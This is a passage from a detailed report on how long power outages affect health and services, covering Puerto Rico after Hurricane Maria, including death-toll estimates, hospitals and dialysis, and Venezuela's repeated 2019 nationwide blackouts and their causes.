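The last family to get power back lived in the hills near Ponce, in the south. Crews spent more than two weeks making roads, bringing in excavators and raising poles to reach the area, according to NPR (2018). Some residents of El Yunque, a national forest in the north-east, disputed that everyone had been reconnected, saying they were still waiting while PREPA and the US Forest Service argued.

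The workforce was also shrinking. The mutual-aid crews had left by early April, and the Corps ended its repairs on 18 May, when about 16,000 customers still had no power. GAO's count of line workers fell from nearly 6,000 in February to about 900 on 29 May. That still left one worker for every 13 or so customers waiting, so the main reason for the delay was the amount of labour each remaining connection took, not a shortage of workers.

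### The grid since 2018

Puerto Rico still has by far the least reliable electricity in the United States. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has tracked its outages since 2021. In 2022, when Hurricane Fiona again blacked out the whole island, the average customer was without power for almost 200 hours, according to EIA's *Even without hurricanes, customers in Puerto Rico lose about 27 hours of power per year* (2025). The average for 2024 was 73 hours. The major blackout on New Year's Eve that year was one of a long run of failures, according to PBS's *Power restored to nearly all of Puerto Rico after major blackout*.

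Puerto Rico's customers lost power for an average of 59 hours in 2025, although no major hurricane struck the island directly that year. EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026) found that ordinary faults and shortages caused 36 of those hours, 19% more than in 2024. On the mainland, such outages average about two hours a year. In April 2025 the entire island lost power for almost two days.

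Reports from the newspaper El Nuevo Día suggest that 2026 has been little better. Grid faults left customers without power for more than 28 hours on average in the fiscal year that ended in June, a record and 8% more than the year before (Guillama Capella, 2026, *Nuevo récord de apagones*). That figure covers a different period from the federal figure and appears to include fewer causes, so the two are not comparable. In late July, failures at two power plants cut off over 310,000 customers (García Melazzo, 2026, *Generation problems at EcoEléctrica and Aguirre left more than 310,000 customers without power*).

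By September the operator had cut off customers 15 times in two months because the plants could not meet demand. That equalled the total for the summer of 2025, and the island still needed about 800 megawatts of extra capacity, according to Guillama Capella's *15 eventos en dos meses* (2026). The next quarterly report showed more frequent but shorter outages, which Guillama Capella's *Más apagones, pero de corta duración* (2026) described as a mixed result.

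Lack of money is no longer the main obstacle, at least on paper. Federal agencies have committed about $14 billion to rebuilding the grid since 2017, but *Puerto Rico Grid Recovery* (GAO, 2026) reports that about 75% of it was still unspent. By December 2025, nine large FEMA projects were complete, and only one of 32 substation projects was. Trees growing too close to the lines cause about half of all outages. By February 2026, federal money had paid for clearing about 400 of the planned 16,000 miles of line.

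People involved in the work told GAO that environmental and historic reviews could add months or years to a project, and that some replacement parts for the old power plants took two years to obtain. Streetlight repairs have moved faster than urgent work on transmission lines because they win approval more easily. PREPA still owns the lines and plants, but two private companies, LUMA Energy and Genera PR, now run them. PREPA's bankruptcy, which began in 2017, was still unresolved in March 2026, and Puerto Rico's government has challenged LUMA's contract in court.

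## Puerto Rico, 2017–2018: failed services, deaths and how people coped

Hurricane Maria probably killed about 3,000 people in Puerto Rico, though the government first counted 64. Most of them died of common illnesses after the storm had passed. Many had spent weeks without electricity at home, and often without running water, a telephone or an open clinic. Researchers have since argued about the total and how many of the deaths the loss of power caused.

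### Telephones and water

For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore and colleagues (2018) interviewed 3,299 randomly chosen households early in 2018 and asked how long each had gone without basic services up to the end of 2017.

| Service | Average days without it, 20 September to 31 December 2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity | 84 |
| Water | 68 |
| Mobile telephone | 41 |

The average household therefore had electricity on fewer than 20 of the first 100 or so days. A straight line through the official restoration figures gives about 70 days without power for the same period, probably because those figures were based on electricity generation until January. The survey may also have over-represented remote households.

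Mobile service failed almost at once. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* (Guerra Velázquez, 2022) reports that about 85% of the island's 1,600 mobile towers stopped working. *Local information sources received the most attention from Puerto Ricans* (Emery, Niles and colleagues, 2021) puts the share at 89%. In the first week, drivers pulled over wherever they found coverage, sometimes dozens of cars at a time, and stood outside holding up their phones. Hospitals could not call ambulances or ask other clinics whether they had room.

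The water supply failed because the treatment plants needed electricity. It came back before household power did, presumably because a utility can put a generator at a pumping station long before crews can rebuild the lines to every house. Until then, some people drank from rivers. By the end of October doctors had recorded 121 cases of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease that spreads through water contaminated by animals, and four confirmed deaths. Guerra Velázquez puts the number of cases at about twice the usual total for a year. The floods would have spread the disease even if the taps had worked, so the power cut explains only part of the rise.

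### Fuel and cash

Fuel was scarce within days because households and businesses with generators needed it as well as drivers. People queued overnight for petrol or diesel. The island produces no oil, so all this fuel came through ports that had also lost power.

Most shops had neither the electricity nor the data connection needed for card payments, so they took only cash. Cash was hard to get because cash machines and many bank branches were not working either. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York flew in banknotes. The German parliament's study had predicted roughly what happened, with cash machines stopping while transfers between banks continued.

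### Hospitals on generators

A month after the storm, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had grid power again, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* (Rivera-Hernandez, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The others depended on generators or had closed. Guerra Velázquez reports that San Jorge Children's Hospital in San Juan ran out of diesel several times a week.

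The most detailed account of the hospitals comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that investigates building failures and opened an investigation of Maria in 2018. *Summary of Hurricane Maria NCST Investigation Progress* (Main and Dillard, 2025) presented its preliminary results. All 16 hospitals in a NIST survey had backup power, and 14 used it. Staff at four of six hospitals said their backup system was built to power the whole building for two weeks, but at two of those four the generators could not meet demand.

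Many hospital backup systems did not power air-conditioning or lifts, and sealed buildings soon became hot and humid for patients and staff. NIST's investigators inspected five hospitals and found that rain had entered all of them, in most cases through damaged roofs and broken windows. Four had lost the use of their lifts, so staff struggled to move patients away from flooded or leaking wards. One hospital had neither electricity nor running water, and its pumps were under floodwater.

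Patients also had trouble reaching a hospital. NIST's team modelled the road network and estimated that 51% of the population had no road access to a hospital immediately after the storm, and 12% still had none a month later. Some people tried as many as seven places before finding care, and most were in poor condition by the time they arrived.

### Medicine and equipment at home

Much of the harm to Puerto Rico's 3.3 million people happened outside hospitals. Hospital generators could not help patients who depended on oxygen machines at home. People with diabetes could not refrigerate their insulin, and people with asthma could not run their nebulisers, which turn medicine into a mist. Kishore and colleagues found that 14% of households had been unable to get medication at some point, and nearly 10% had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity.

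### Why the first count was 64

The figure of 64 came from death certificates and omitted most indirect deaths. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before the storm, Puerto Rico had not adopted the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly. Doctors had no training in when to mention the hurricane on a death certificate. The island's health department later made this training compulsory.

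Disaster deaths are often misclassified outside Puerto Rico too. *Characterization of Morbidity and Mortality* (Mitrani-Reiser and Kirsch, 2022) attributes this to a lack of standards for deciding which deaths count as disaster deaths. NIST expects to recommend such standards when it finishes its investigation.

### The survey and the 4,645 deaths

To avoid relying on death certificates, Kishore and colleagues asked households whether anyone had died. The households reported 38 deaths between the storm and the end of 2017. The researchers scaled this up to the whole island, compared it with the same months of 2016, and estimated 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 793 to 8,498.

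The interval is so wide because the survey recorded only 38 deaths. The households had about 9,500 members, so each death represented roughly 350 on the island. Chance alone could easily have produced 12 deaths more or fewer, which would move the estimate by about 4,000 either way.

The survey also missed the deaths of people who lived alone, because nobody was left in the household to report them. Kishore and colleagues corrected for this in a second estimate of 5,740, with a similarly wide interval. Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths in the survey to delayed or interrupted medical care, but that is only a dozen or so people, so it is weak evidence of the proportion across the island.

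Newspapers often reported the estimate of 4,645 deaths without its confidence interval. The survey showed convincingly that 64 was far too low, but it could not distinguish between one thousand deaths and eight thousand.

### Estimates from registered deaths

In *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico*, Santos-Burgoa and colleagues (2018) estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, with an interval from 2,658 to 3,290. They took deaths from all causes from the death register, which covers nearly every death on the island, and compared them with the number expected from earlier years, adjusting for age, sex and season. They used air-passenger records to estimate how many people had left. Puerto Rico's government had commissioned the study and adopted its figure as the official toll.

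Other researchers got different totals from much the same register. Santos-Lozada and Howard (2018), in *Use of Death Counts From Vital Statistics to Calculate Excess Deaths in Puerto Rico*, found 1,139 excess deaths by the end of December. Cowan and colleagues simply compared two periods of about six and a half months, one before the storm and one after, and found 1,650 more deaths in the later one.

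| Study | Evidence | Period | Excess deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | Death register | September to December 2017 | 1,139 |
| Kishore and colleagues | 3,299 households | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues | Death register, adjusted for people who left | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |
| Cowan and colleagues | Death register, compared with one earlier year | 13 September 2017 to 31 March 2018 | 1,650 |

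### Why the estimates differ

The two studies cover different periods, which accounts for some of the difference. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues estimated about 2,100 deaths by the end of December. That is less than half of the survey's 4,645 for nearly the same months, but it is well inside the survey's interval, so the two studies don't really contradict each other.

The studies that used the register disagree mainly about migration, which lowers the expected number of deaths. Its importance is clear in the figures from Cowan and colleagues, who counted 16,860 deaths before the storm and 18,510 after it.

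| Assumed fall in population | Deaths expected after the storm | Excess deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16,860 | 1,650 |
| 3% (the census estimates that Cowan and colleagues used) | about 16,330 | about 2,180 |
| 8% | about 15,510 | about 3,000 |

Santos-Burgoa and colleagues estimated that the population had fallen by about 8% by February 2018. Applying 8% to the whole period overstates the adjustment somewhat, since people left gradually. Still, an assumption about how many people had left can almost double the estimated death toll.

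The age and health of those who left also matter. About three-quarters of the people who died were 65 or older. If mostly young families left, the number of expected deaths would have barely changed, and the estimate in the bottom row of the table would be too high. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues reduced this problem by modelling age groups separately. The estimate could also be too low, because people who left in poor health and died in Florida do not appear in Puerto Rico's register.

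For these reasons, the true uncertainty is wider than the interval of 2,658 to 3,290 deaths suggests. Even so, 2,975 is the best single figure available. A review that Cowan and colleagues cite compared the methods and estimated 3,000 to 3,500 deaths after adjusting for displacement. Rivera-Hernandez and colleagues report estimates from 910 to 4,645 and say most are nearer the low end, though many of the low estimates cover only a few months or don't adjust for people who left.

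The Associated Press still puts the death toll at 2,975, as in *Federal audit finds Puerto Rico awaiting billions of dollars* (Coto, 2026). Higher figures also still circulate on the island. *A nueve años de María* (Zayas, 2026), a photo essay in El Nuevo Día for the ninth anniversary, gives more than 5,000 deaths.

### What people died of

The change in causes of death fits failed services much better than wind or water. Cowan and colleagues found the following changes between the two periods, after adjusting the risk of death for the smaller population.

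| Cause of death | Before | After | Change in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiovascular disease | 2,656 | 3,023 | +18% |
| Diabetes | 1,766 | 1,966 | +15% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1,205 | 1,437 | +23% |
| Chronic respiratory disease | 864 | 985 | +18% |
| Sepsis | 409 | 566 | +43% |
| Suicide | 104 | 142 | +41% |
| Cancer | 2,883 | 2,757 | −1% |

Deaths registered as accidents rose from 527 to 589, accounting for 62 of the 1,650 extra deaths. This category should include drownings, landslides, falls from roofs, generator fires and carbon monoxide poisoning. Doctors may have recorded some accidents under other causes, but they would have had to misclassify several hundred for accidents to account for a large share of the extra deaths.

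NIST's interviews support the same conclusion. Its investigators spoke to relatives of 410 people who died in the first two weeks. NIST (2025) reported that only about a tenth of the 410 died on the day the storm struck, and that few died of injuries. Most had at least two existing illnesses. More than half of the deaths in those two weeks happened after a hospital had admitted the patient. So hospitals were still taking people in, but many patients arrived too late or went to a ward without proper power.

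NIST's findings may change. Main and Dillard reported them without uncertainty estimates, and the 410 families chosen may over-represent certain kinds of death. On its *News and Updates* page, NIST promised draft reports for public comment in 2026, but in August NIST (2026) was still scheduling progress updates, the next for 23 and 24 September.

Cowan and colleagues also mapped deaths from chronic diseases by neighbourhood and found 45 areas that became hot spots after the storm and 102 that were hot spots both before and after. Neighbourhoods with more people over 65, more blocks of flats and more households without a car were more likely to be in one of these groups. The link with age is expected, because the maps used crude death rates and old people die more often anywhere. Living in a flat or without a car could make an outage more dangerous, because a frail person on the eighth floor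 needs a lift to get out and a pump to get water, and a person without a car can't drive from clinic to clinic looking for care. But many blocks of flats in Puerto Rico house older people, so the link with flats may reflect the residents' age more than any effect of the building.

### How much of the toll came from the loss of power

Nobody has divided the 2,975 deaths by cause, and this cannot be done from the register, but the evidence supports a rough ranking. Direct injuries from wind, floods and landslides caused a small share of the deaths, probably a few hundred at most. Blocked roads were an important cause in the first weeks, when half the island could not drive to a hospital, but a much smaller one after October.

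Excess deaths continued after the roads reopened. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues estimate that almost 900 of them, about 30%, came in January and February. Between 10% and 40% of customers still had no electricity in those months, so the long power cut was a likely cause, along with leaking houses, a lack of doctors and illnesses that had worsened in the autumn.

Excess deaths fell from about 20 a day before the new year to about 15 a day after it, while the share of customers without power fell much faster. Either the harm outlasted the outage, or the adjustment for migration, which was largest in the last months, inflated the count of late deaths.

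Main and Dillard found that the longer a hospital or school went without power, the lower its odds of moving on to the next stage of recovery. Operators of water, transport and telephone systems also ranked shortages of temporary power and fuel among the main reasons for their delays. But longer outages tended to occur in places with more damage of every kind, so other damage, such as landslides, may explain some of the slower recovery.

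Failed services probably caused most of the deaths, and the loss of power was the largest reason they failed. A deliberate shutdown would leave roads, roofs and hospital wards intact, so the same number of days without electricity should kill fewer people than it did in Puerto Rico.

### Dialysis patients as a test

People with kidney failure could be expected to be among the first to die. Most need dialysis several times a week, and each session uses electricity and a lot of clean water. Clinics in Puerto Rico ran short of generator fuel, water and telephone service, and some patients went for days without treatment. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about half of the dialysis patients in the affected area missed at least one session. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, more dialysis patients died than usual.

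Rivera-Hernandez and colleagues expected to find the same in Puerto Rico. They followed 11,652 patients who received dialysis on the island between 2012 and early 2020, and compared the trends before and after October 2017. Before the hurricane, about 8% of patients died within six months, and the rate did not rise afterwards.

Dialysis patients seem to have been protected because officials and clinics had made their treatment a priority and because many patients left the island. Some clinics brought in generators, water filters and supplies from the mainland. The number of patients receiving dialysis in Puerto Rico fell by 261 per quarter, or 9.2%. The share who had at least one session elsewhere in the following quarter rose from 7.1% to about 13%, with Florida the most common destination.

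The study has two weaknesses as a test of the first weeks after the storm. It treats 1 October as the start of the hurricane period, so a patient who died in late September because they could not get dialysis is counted in the death rate before the storm. It also estimates only one change in level and one in trend over ten quarters, so a sharp rise that lasted two or three months would be mostly averaged out.

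Death certificates do show a rise in deaths from end-stage kidney disease. Cowan and colleagues counted 490 before the storm and 556 after it, a 17% increase in risk that was barely statistically significant. Some of those people may never have been on dialysis. Together, the two studies suggest that some kidney patients died in the disruption, but far fewer than would be expected if treatment had stopped for weeks.

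The loss of power did not kill people in proportion to their need for electricity, since dialysis patients, who depend on it, did not suffer a heavy toll. Fewer than 3,000 of them were in treatment, and the authorities knew which clinics they attended, which made them easier to help. About one Puerto Rican in six has diabetes, and more than two in five have high blood pressure. No government could fly that many people to Florida or deliver supplies to each of them. Any plan for a deliberate shutdown could probably protect a small, known group such as dialysis patients, but not everyone with a chronic illness.

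### Generators, solar panels and shared kitchens

Households that could afford a generator bought one. A small petrol generator uses around half a gallon an hour, so running it for six hours a day over 90 days would take about 270 gallons. At $3 a gallon, the fuel would cost roughly $800, on top of several hundred dollars for the generator. The median household income in Puerto Rico was about $20,000 a year. Guerra Velázquez reports that people who could not pay for generators or fuel spent months without any electricity.

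Generators can also kill. Carbon monoxide from their exhaust poisons people who run them indoors or beside a window, and refuelling a hot engine can start a fire. Accidental deaths rose only slightly, so if doctors classified generator deaths correctly, there were at most several dozen. Non-fatal poisonings and burns were probably much more common.

Solar panels helped only a few people in 2017, because most homes had none and a rooftop system without a battery normally shuts off when the grid fails, so that it can't electrocute line workers. The systems that had batteries were disproportionately valuable. Casa Pueblo, a community centre in the mountain town of Adjuntas, had one, and neighbours came to charge phones and run medical devices. In October, Tesla installed panels and batteries at a children's hospital in San Juan.

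Neighbours pooled food and gas stoves, and volunteers in towns such as Caguas set up mutual aid centres that cooked for whole districts. World Central Kitchen, a charity run by the chef José Andrés, served more than three million meals from kitchens across the island.

Almost all schools lost power, for an average of 102 days, and only 22% of the schools NIST surveyed had backup electricity before the storm. Some shelters stayed open far longer than planned. All five shelters that NIST examined had water tanks, but four had trouble supplying drinking water.

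Guerra Velázquez cites a survey of nearly 100,000 pupils conducted between February and June 2018. Five to nine months after the storm, a sixth still had no electricity, and about 7% reported clinically significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

### News by radio, and public order

With the internet down, battery-powered radios were the main source of news. WAPA Radio, an AM station, stayed on the air throughout, and families used it to send messages to relatives. Emery and colleagues studied a sample of Twitter posts from the first weeks and found that people on the island and their contacts passed on information from local journalists and politicians far more than from celebrities or global news networks. The sample can't represent people without a signal, who were most of the population, but it suggests that a government should give its information to local broadcasters first.

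There was nothing like a general collapse of order in Puerto Rico, although most homes had no power for two months or more. The forecasts from before 2017 had predicted that society would break down in the second week. There were thefts, and people fought over places in fuel queues. In the death register, Cowan and colleagues counted 382 homicides in the period before Maria and 416 in the period after it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

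Suicides rose more clearly. Despair at home seems to have been a greater danger than violence in the street.

### Leaving, and help from the mainland

Many people coped by leaving. Guerra Velázquez puts the population loss at about 130,000, or 4%, the largest in the island's history. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues put the number of people away in February 2018 at roughly twice that. The figures probably differ because many of those who left came back within months. Puerto Ricans are US citizens, so they needed no visa, and many had relatives in Florida or New York who could take them in.

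Leaving the island was easier for younger dialysis patients, so older patients, who were at greatest risk, were less likely to go. The share treated off the island rose by 5.3 percentage points among patients under 65 and by 3.5 points among older patients, though the latter increase could have been due to chance.

The island depended almost completely on the outside for essentials, including diesel, food, medicines, generators, banknotes and repair crews. This makes Puerto Rico a poor test of the most extreme forecasts. At a tenth of the death rate implied by the 90% forecast, its population of 3.3 million would have had almost 25,000 extra deaths in a month. The actual excess averaged about 600 a month until the end of 2017. But the forecast concerned a whole country without power, while Puerto Rico had help from a mainland of more than 300 million people with working ports, refineries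 and hospitals. If the mainland had also lost power, the tankers might not have sailed, and the dialysis patients would have had nowhere to go.

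## Venezuela, 2019: repeated nationwide blackouts

On 7 March 2019 about 90% of Venezuela, a country of roughly 30 million people, lost power within a few hours. Most of the country stayed dark for several days, and up to four more nationwide blackouts followed before the end of the month. The grid probably failed because of a brush fire under badly maintained lines, and it stayed down because the country lacked the power plants, parts and staff to restart it quickly.

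### One dam and three lines

Venezuela gets about 80% of its electricity from the Guri dam on the Caroní River, in the south-east. Most Venezuelans live far to the north and west, and three 765-kilovolt lines carry the power towards them. A second route, at 400 kilovolts, is much weaker. In *ANÁLISIS DE FALLA DEL SISTEMA ELÉCTRICO NACIONAL*, a fault analysis from the Central University of Venezuela, Molina Guzmán (2019) estimated that this route could bring the centre and west only 15 to 20% of the output of Guri and two smaller dams, or about 1,300 to 2,000 megawatts for most of the population.

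Plants that burn gas or oil were supposed to cover such a loss, but few of them worked. Only 395 of their 2,918 megawatts were working in Zulia, the western state around Maracaibo, and 2,400 of 10,360 in the central region. Chatham House, a British research institute, estimates that the country had about 10.5 gigawatts of capacity available in 2019, including dams, which was less than a third of the 36 gigawatts installed.

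*Blackouts in Venezuela*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes how the plants got into this state. The government had kept electricity prices frozen since 2002, so customers paid about a fifth of what their power cost to produce. Corpoelec, the state monopoly, could not afford proper maintenance. The country had too few pipelines to supply its plants with gas, so many burned diesel instead, which damaged them. Corruption used up much of the available money. The new Tocoma dam had cost over $10 billion by 2019 and had produced no electricity. A union leader estimated that almost half of Corpoelec's skilled employees had left the country.

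Venezuela's dependence on a few dams began before Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, as government supporters point out, but it grew afterwards. By Molina Guzmán's figures, hydropower's share of generation rose from 64% in 2013 to about 85% in 2019, mainly because the other plants were breaking down.

### How the grid failed on 7 March

Molina Guzmán reconstructed the failure five days later.

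1. A fire near the Malena substation, beside the Orinoco River, overheated the 765-kilovolt lines. Protective equipment disconnected them at about five in the afternoon.
2. Guri suddenly had no customers for 7,000 to 8,000 megawatts, about 80% of what the three dams were sending out. Water was still driving the turbines, so they sped up and the frequency rose.
3. Control systems disconnected some of the generators to bring the frequency down. The surplus was too large, and operators had to shut down the whole plant.
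4. The two smaller dams could not hold the frequency steady, and they disconnected too.
5. The plants burning gas and oil had been running in step with Guri, and without it they also dropped out.

Caracas Chronicles' *Nationwide Blackout in Venezuela* (2019) describes the first step slightly differently, with one line failing and the other two overloading. It compares the result to a bicycle chain snapping while the rider is pedalling.

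This collapse began when Guri, which had been working normally, lost most of its demand at once, not because electricity was short. A deliberate shutdown carries the same risk if it is not done in steps.

### Why the restart took a week

The same lines had failed in April 2008, also presumably because of a forest fire. That blackout affected 13 states and the capital for nearly five hours, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Two Power Plants Restore Power after Tuesday's Major Blackout in Venezuela* (2008). In 2019, the electricity minister promised to restore power in three hours. Molina Guzmán thought four to six hours would have been enough, as in 2008, given working equipment, communications and qualified staff.

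Guri should have been an advantage, because hydroelectric plants are the easiest kind to use for a black start. But Crisis Group's *The Darkest Hours* (2019) recounts that power in one part of Caracas came back after 22 hours, soon failed again and stayed off for another 32. By 12 March, much of Zulia had been without power for over 100 hours.

Molina Guzmán offered two explanations. If the fire had badly damaged the Malena substation, only the weak 400-kilovolt route would be left, and repairs would take 15 to 60 days. If the turbines had spun too fast and been damaged, repairs would take one to three years. Power returned first to the eastern states, which the 400-kilovolt lines serve, and this fits the first explanation better. Molina Guzmán inferred all this from the pattern of outages, without inspecting either site.

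Later accounts named the restart itself as a third cause. Corpoelec officials told the energy news service Argus that several transformers had exploded as staff tried to restore power, which led to the blackouts of late March. Argus' *Blackouts cut Venezuela Mar oil output* (2019) also quotes a union official who said that almost 30,000 skilled technicians had left since 2017 and that unskilled political appointees had replaced them. The consultancy IHS Markit reported that unskilled workers' repeated attempts to restore power had damaged generators, lines and transformers.

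A badly managed restart could therefore cause the damage that a deliberate shutdown avoids. The risk would be greatest where staff had never practised a black start, or where many had stopped coming to work during the weeks without power.

| Date in 2019 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7 to 14 March | First nationwide blackout, with much of the country back by the 14th |
| 25 to 28 March | 14 to 16 of the 23 states lose power again, and most cities recover within three days |
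| 29, 30 and 31 March | Three more large blackouts |
| 31 March | President Nicolás Maduro announces 30 days of rationing |
| 9 April | Parts of Caracas and over 20 states lose power despite the rationing |
| 22 July | Another blackout affects 19 states |

Millions of people missed Maduro's televised announcement of the rationing because their power was off. The next day a senior Corpoelec official told Argus that only 6 of the country's 34 gigawatts of generating capacity were working.

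### Sabotage or a brush fire?

Maduro's government blamed the United States within hours. It said that hackers had shut down Guri and that "electromagnetic" attacks had followed. Maduro later suggested that a sniper had caused the blackout of 25 March. The government published no evidence for any of these claims. Crisis Group notes that the government had blamed sabotage for virtually every earlier major blackout. ABC News' *Major power outage hits Venezuela's capital, with Maduro government blaming 'sabotage'* reports that it blamed sabotage again for a nationwide outage in August 2024.

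Engineers replied that Guri's controls run on a network with no internet connection. This makes a cyberattack harder but does not rule it out, since someone can carry malicious software in by hand.

The physical evidence for a fire is better. José Aguilar, an expert on the Venezuelan grid, and a mapping specialist at Texas Tech University compared heat readings from a weather satellite with the routes of power lines. They found three fires close to the 765-kilovolt lines on 7 March, and others near lower-voltage lines the day before. But iNFOnews' *Engineer*, an Associated Press story, also reports his caution that only the grid control centre's files could settle the matter. Fires are common in the dry season, so the finding would be more convincing if Aguilar had also checked how often fires burn that close to the lines without causing a blackout.

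Other evidence also suggests a fire. Two engineers said that routine clearing of brush beneath the lines had stopped three years earlier, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. The company that once ran the dam used to watch for fires from helicopters, but workers said no quick-response system was left (The Washington Times, 2019). Corpoelec's own officials privately blamed a brush fire. A fire is therefore by far the most likely trigger. In any case, sabotage on 7 March could not explain why most backup plants had been out of order for months or years.

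US sanctions on the state oil company began in late January 2019 and further restricted diesel imports, which may have slowed the recovery. They can't account for the state of the plants, because an internal ministry report had already put generation at about a third of capacity in October 2018. Crisis Group noted that the government did not blame the sanctions for the blackout.

### What failed, day by day

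| Day | Date | Services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 March | The Caracas metro, water pumps and most card payments stop |
| 2 | 8 March | Schools and most workplaces close, and about half of 23 surveyed hospitals have generator trouble |
| 3 | 9 March | 95% of dialysis units are idle, and 96% of the telecommunications network is down after an explosion at a power station |
| 4 | 10 March | People queue for hours to buy water |
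| 5 | 11 March | Caracas residents fill containers from drains |
| 6 | 12 March | Power returns to some areas, while much of Zulia passes 100 hours without it |
| 8 | 14 March | Much of the country has power, though often with interruptions |

The water supply failed about as quickly as the German parliament's study had predicted. Caracas normally needs 20,000 litres a second, much of it pumped uphill. A former head of the city's water company said the flow fell to 13,000 litres a second and then stopped. Reservoirs also ran low, according to Circle of Blue, a water news organisation.

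Drivers parked along motorways wherever they could get a mobile signal, as Puerto Ricans had done after Hurricane Maria. Although Venezuela has the world's largest oil reserves, drivers also queued for petrol because few filling stations had generators to run their pumps. In Maracaibo the wait could last 24 hours.

### Hospitals and dialysis

Doctors for Health, a network of Venezuelan doctors, regularly surveys the country's 40 main hospitals. All 40 had generators, according to Panamá América's *Falta de agua y luz, reportan los 40 hospitales más importantes*, but far fewer had working ones.

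According to Notife's *El mortal apagón en un hospital de Caracas*, the network's survey for November 2018 to January 2019 found that only 55% of them did. At the start of the March blackout, about half of the 23 hospitals the network reached had failing generators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). During the 25 March blackout, 53% of the hospitals it monitored had generator power and 71% had no water. Doctors told MercoPress (2019) that the idle generators were broken or had no fuel.

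The health minister, Carlos Alvarado, said that 90% of the generators in public hospitals were working, but Crisis Group reported that half of the country's hospitals had no generator, a figure that presumably includes many small hospitals. The best estimate for the large hospitals is about half, though the three surveys behind it all come from the same network, which openly criticized the government's health policy. In Puerto Rico, 14 of the 16 hospitals in NIST's survey had run on backup power.

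A hospital could also lose essential services without losing all its power. On 25 March, doctors at the Coromoto Hospital in Maracaibo were about to take Yamilex Álvarez off a ventilator after brain surgery. Salas (2019), in *VENEZUELA*, an article for Amnesty International, recounts that they could not run the scanner to check the operation, so she stayed on the ventilator. She had bleeding in her lungs and needed a tracheostomy, an opening cut in the windpipe. She left intensive care alive, so a count of deaths would not capture the harm to her.

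In Mérida, in the Andes, laboratories could not do basic blood tests. Smaller clinics there sent newborns to the main hospital because they had no electricity to resuscitate them, and many arrived with no signs of life, according to a hospital source in Caracas Chronicles' *Why We Should Be More Concerned than Ever* (2019).

More than 10,000 Venezuelans depended on dialysis. By the third day of the blackout, 95% of dialysis units had stopped, the patients' group Codevida told AFP, in a story carried by Radio América. In Táchira state, a man lent his generator so that patients could be treated. Some had gone without dialysis since Thursday and were already swollen and weak.

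Puerto Rico's clinics had faced the same shortages but had help from the mainland. Venezuelan hospital staff said the government had sent no supplies and coordinated no response. A government planning a deliberate shutdown would have to organise supplies and a coordinated response before it cut the power.

### Counting the dead

Published death counts range from about 20 to over 40, but the health ministry denied that the blackout had killed anyone. Panamá América's *Aseguran que el apagón ya cobró la vida de más de 80* (2019) explains how two of the counts were made. The figure of more than 80 deaths in its headline seems to be a mistake for the 80 hours the blackout had lasted. The highest official figure is in the UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Human rights in the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2019).

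| Who counted | Deaths | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codevida, 9 March | 15 | Dialysis patients: nine in Zulia, four in a Caracas hospital and two in Trujillo |
| Doctors for Health, 10 March | 21 | Reports from 40 large hospitals |
| José Manuel Olivares, an opposition deputy and doctor, 11 March | 24 | A personal tally of deaths directly linked to the blackout |
| Doctors for Health, later in the week | 26 | The same 40 hospitals |
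| OHCHR | 40 | One interview and a newsletter from Convite, a Venezuelan charity, covering all the March outages |

The totals above 40 probably come from adding the 26 hospital deaths to Codevida's 15 dialysis deaths, which makes 41. If so, they may include some people twice, because at least four of the dialysis patients died in a large hospital.

Some of the 15 dialysis patients might have died that week anyway. In Puerto Rico, about 8% of dialysis patients died every six months in normal times. At that rate, about nine out of 10,000 patients would die in the two days that Codevida's count covers. Codevida attributed the 15 deaths to missed treatment but did not publish case details.

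Doctors for Health counted 21 hospital deaths in the first 80 hours of the March blackout, or about six a day. That is roughly eight times the usual rate. In the two months to mid-January 2019, the network had linked 49 deaths to power cuts, or 0.8 a day. Deaths linked to ordinary power cuts also add up. Diario La Región (2023) reported that the network counted 261 in 2022, which is ten times its total for the March blackout.

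These counts leave out people who died at home or in smaller hospitals, and the 40 hospitals may not have reported every case. One medical official attributed about half of 47 deaths in Maracaibo's main hospital to the blackout. If that is right, this one hospital had nearly as many blackout deaths as Doctors for Health recorded nationwide.

Estimating excess deaths, the method used in Puerto Rico, is difficult for Venezuela because the expected number of deaths is uncertain. OHCHR found that official statistics had been scarce since at least 2015 and were lacking altogether in some fields, and more than three million people had emigrated.

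Even perfect records could not confirm a toll of 40. At an ordinary death rate of about 7 per 1,000 people a year, about 4,000 people would die in Venezuela in a week, and an excess below about 130 would be indistinguishable from random variation.

A toll of several hundred is plausible and would be detectable. Puerto Rico had about 20 excess deaths a day in the months after Maria. The same rate in a population of 30 million would mean almost 1,300 deaths in a week. Venezuela's toll was probably lower, because its people were younger and its roads and roofs were undamaged. But its hospitals were in much worse condition, so the true toll could easily be several times the published counts.

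### Looting in Maracaibo

Looters attacked about 500 businesses in Maracaibo, Venezuela's second city, during the first blackout. In Caracas, looters attacked a few supermarkets and shopping streets, and police used tear gas and arrested at least 50 people.

Maracaibo had been without power for longer. Residents described outages of up to 120 hours at a stretch, while parts of Caracas had some supply within a day. Food was rotting in the heat, and people could not buy more without cash. Policing also differed, with officers in Maracaibo coming late or staying away. Alvarenga (2019), also writing for Amnesty International, quotes a resident of Zulia who said that no officers were on the streets to protect people. Zulia had also had frequent power cuts for years, so people were already angry when the blackout began.

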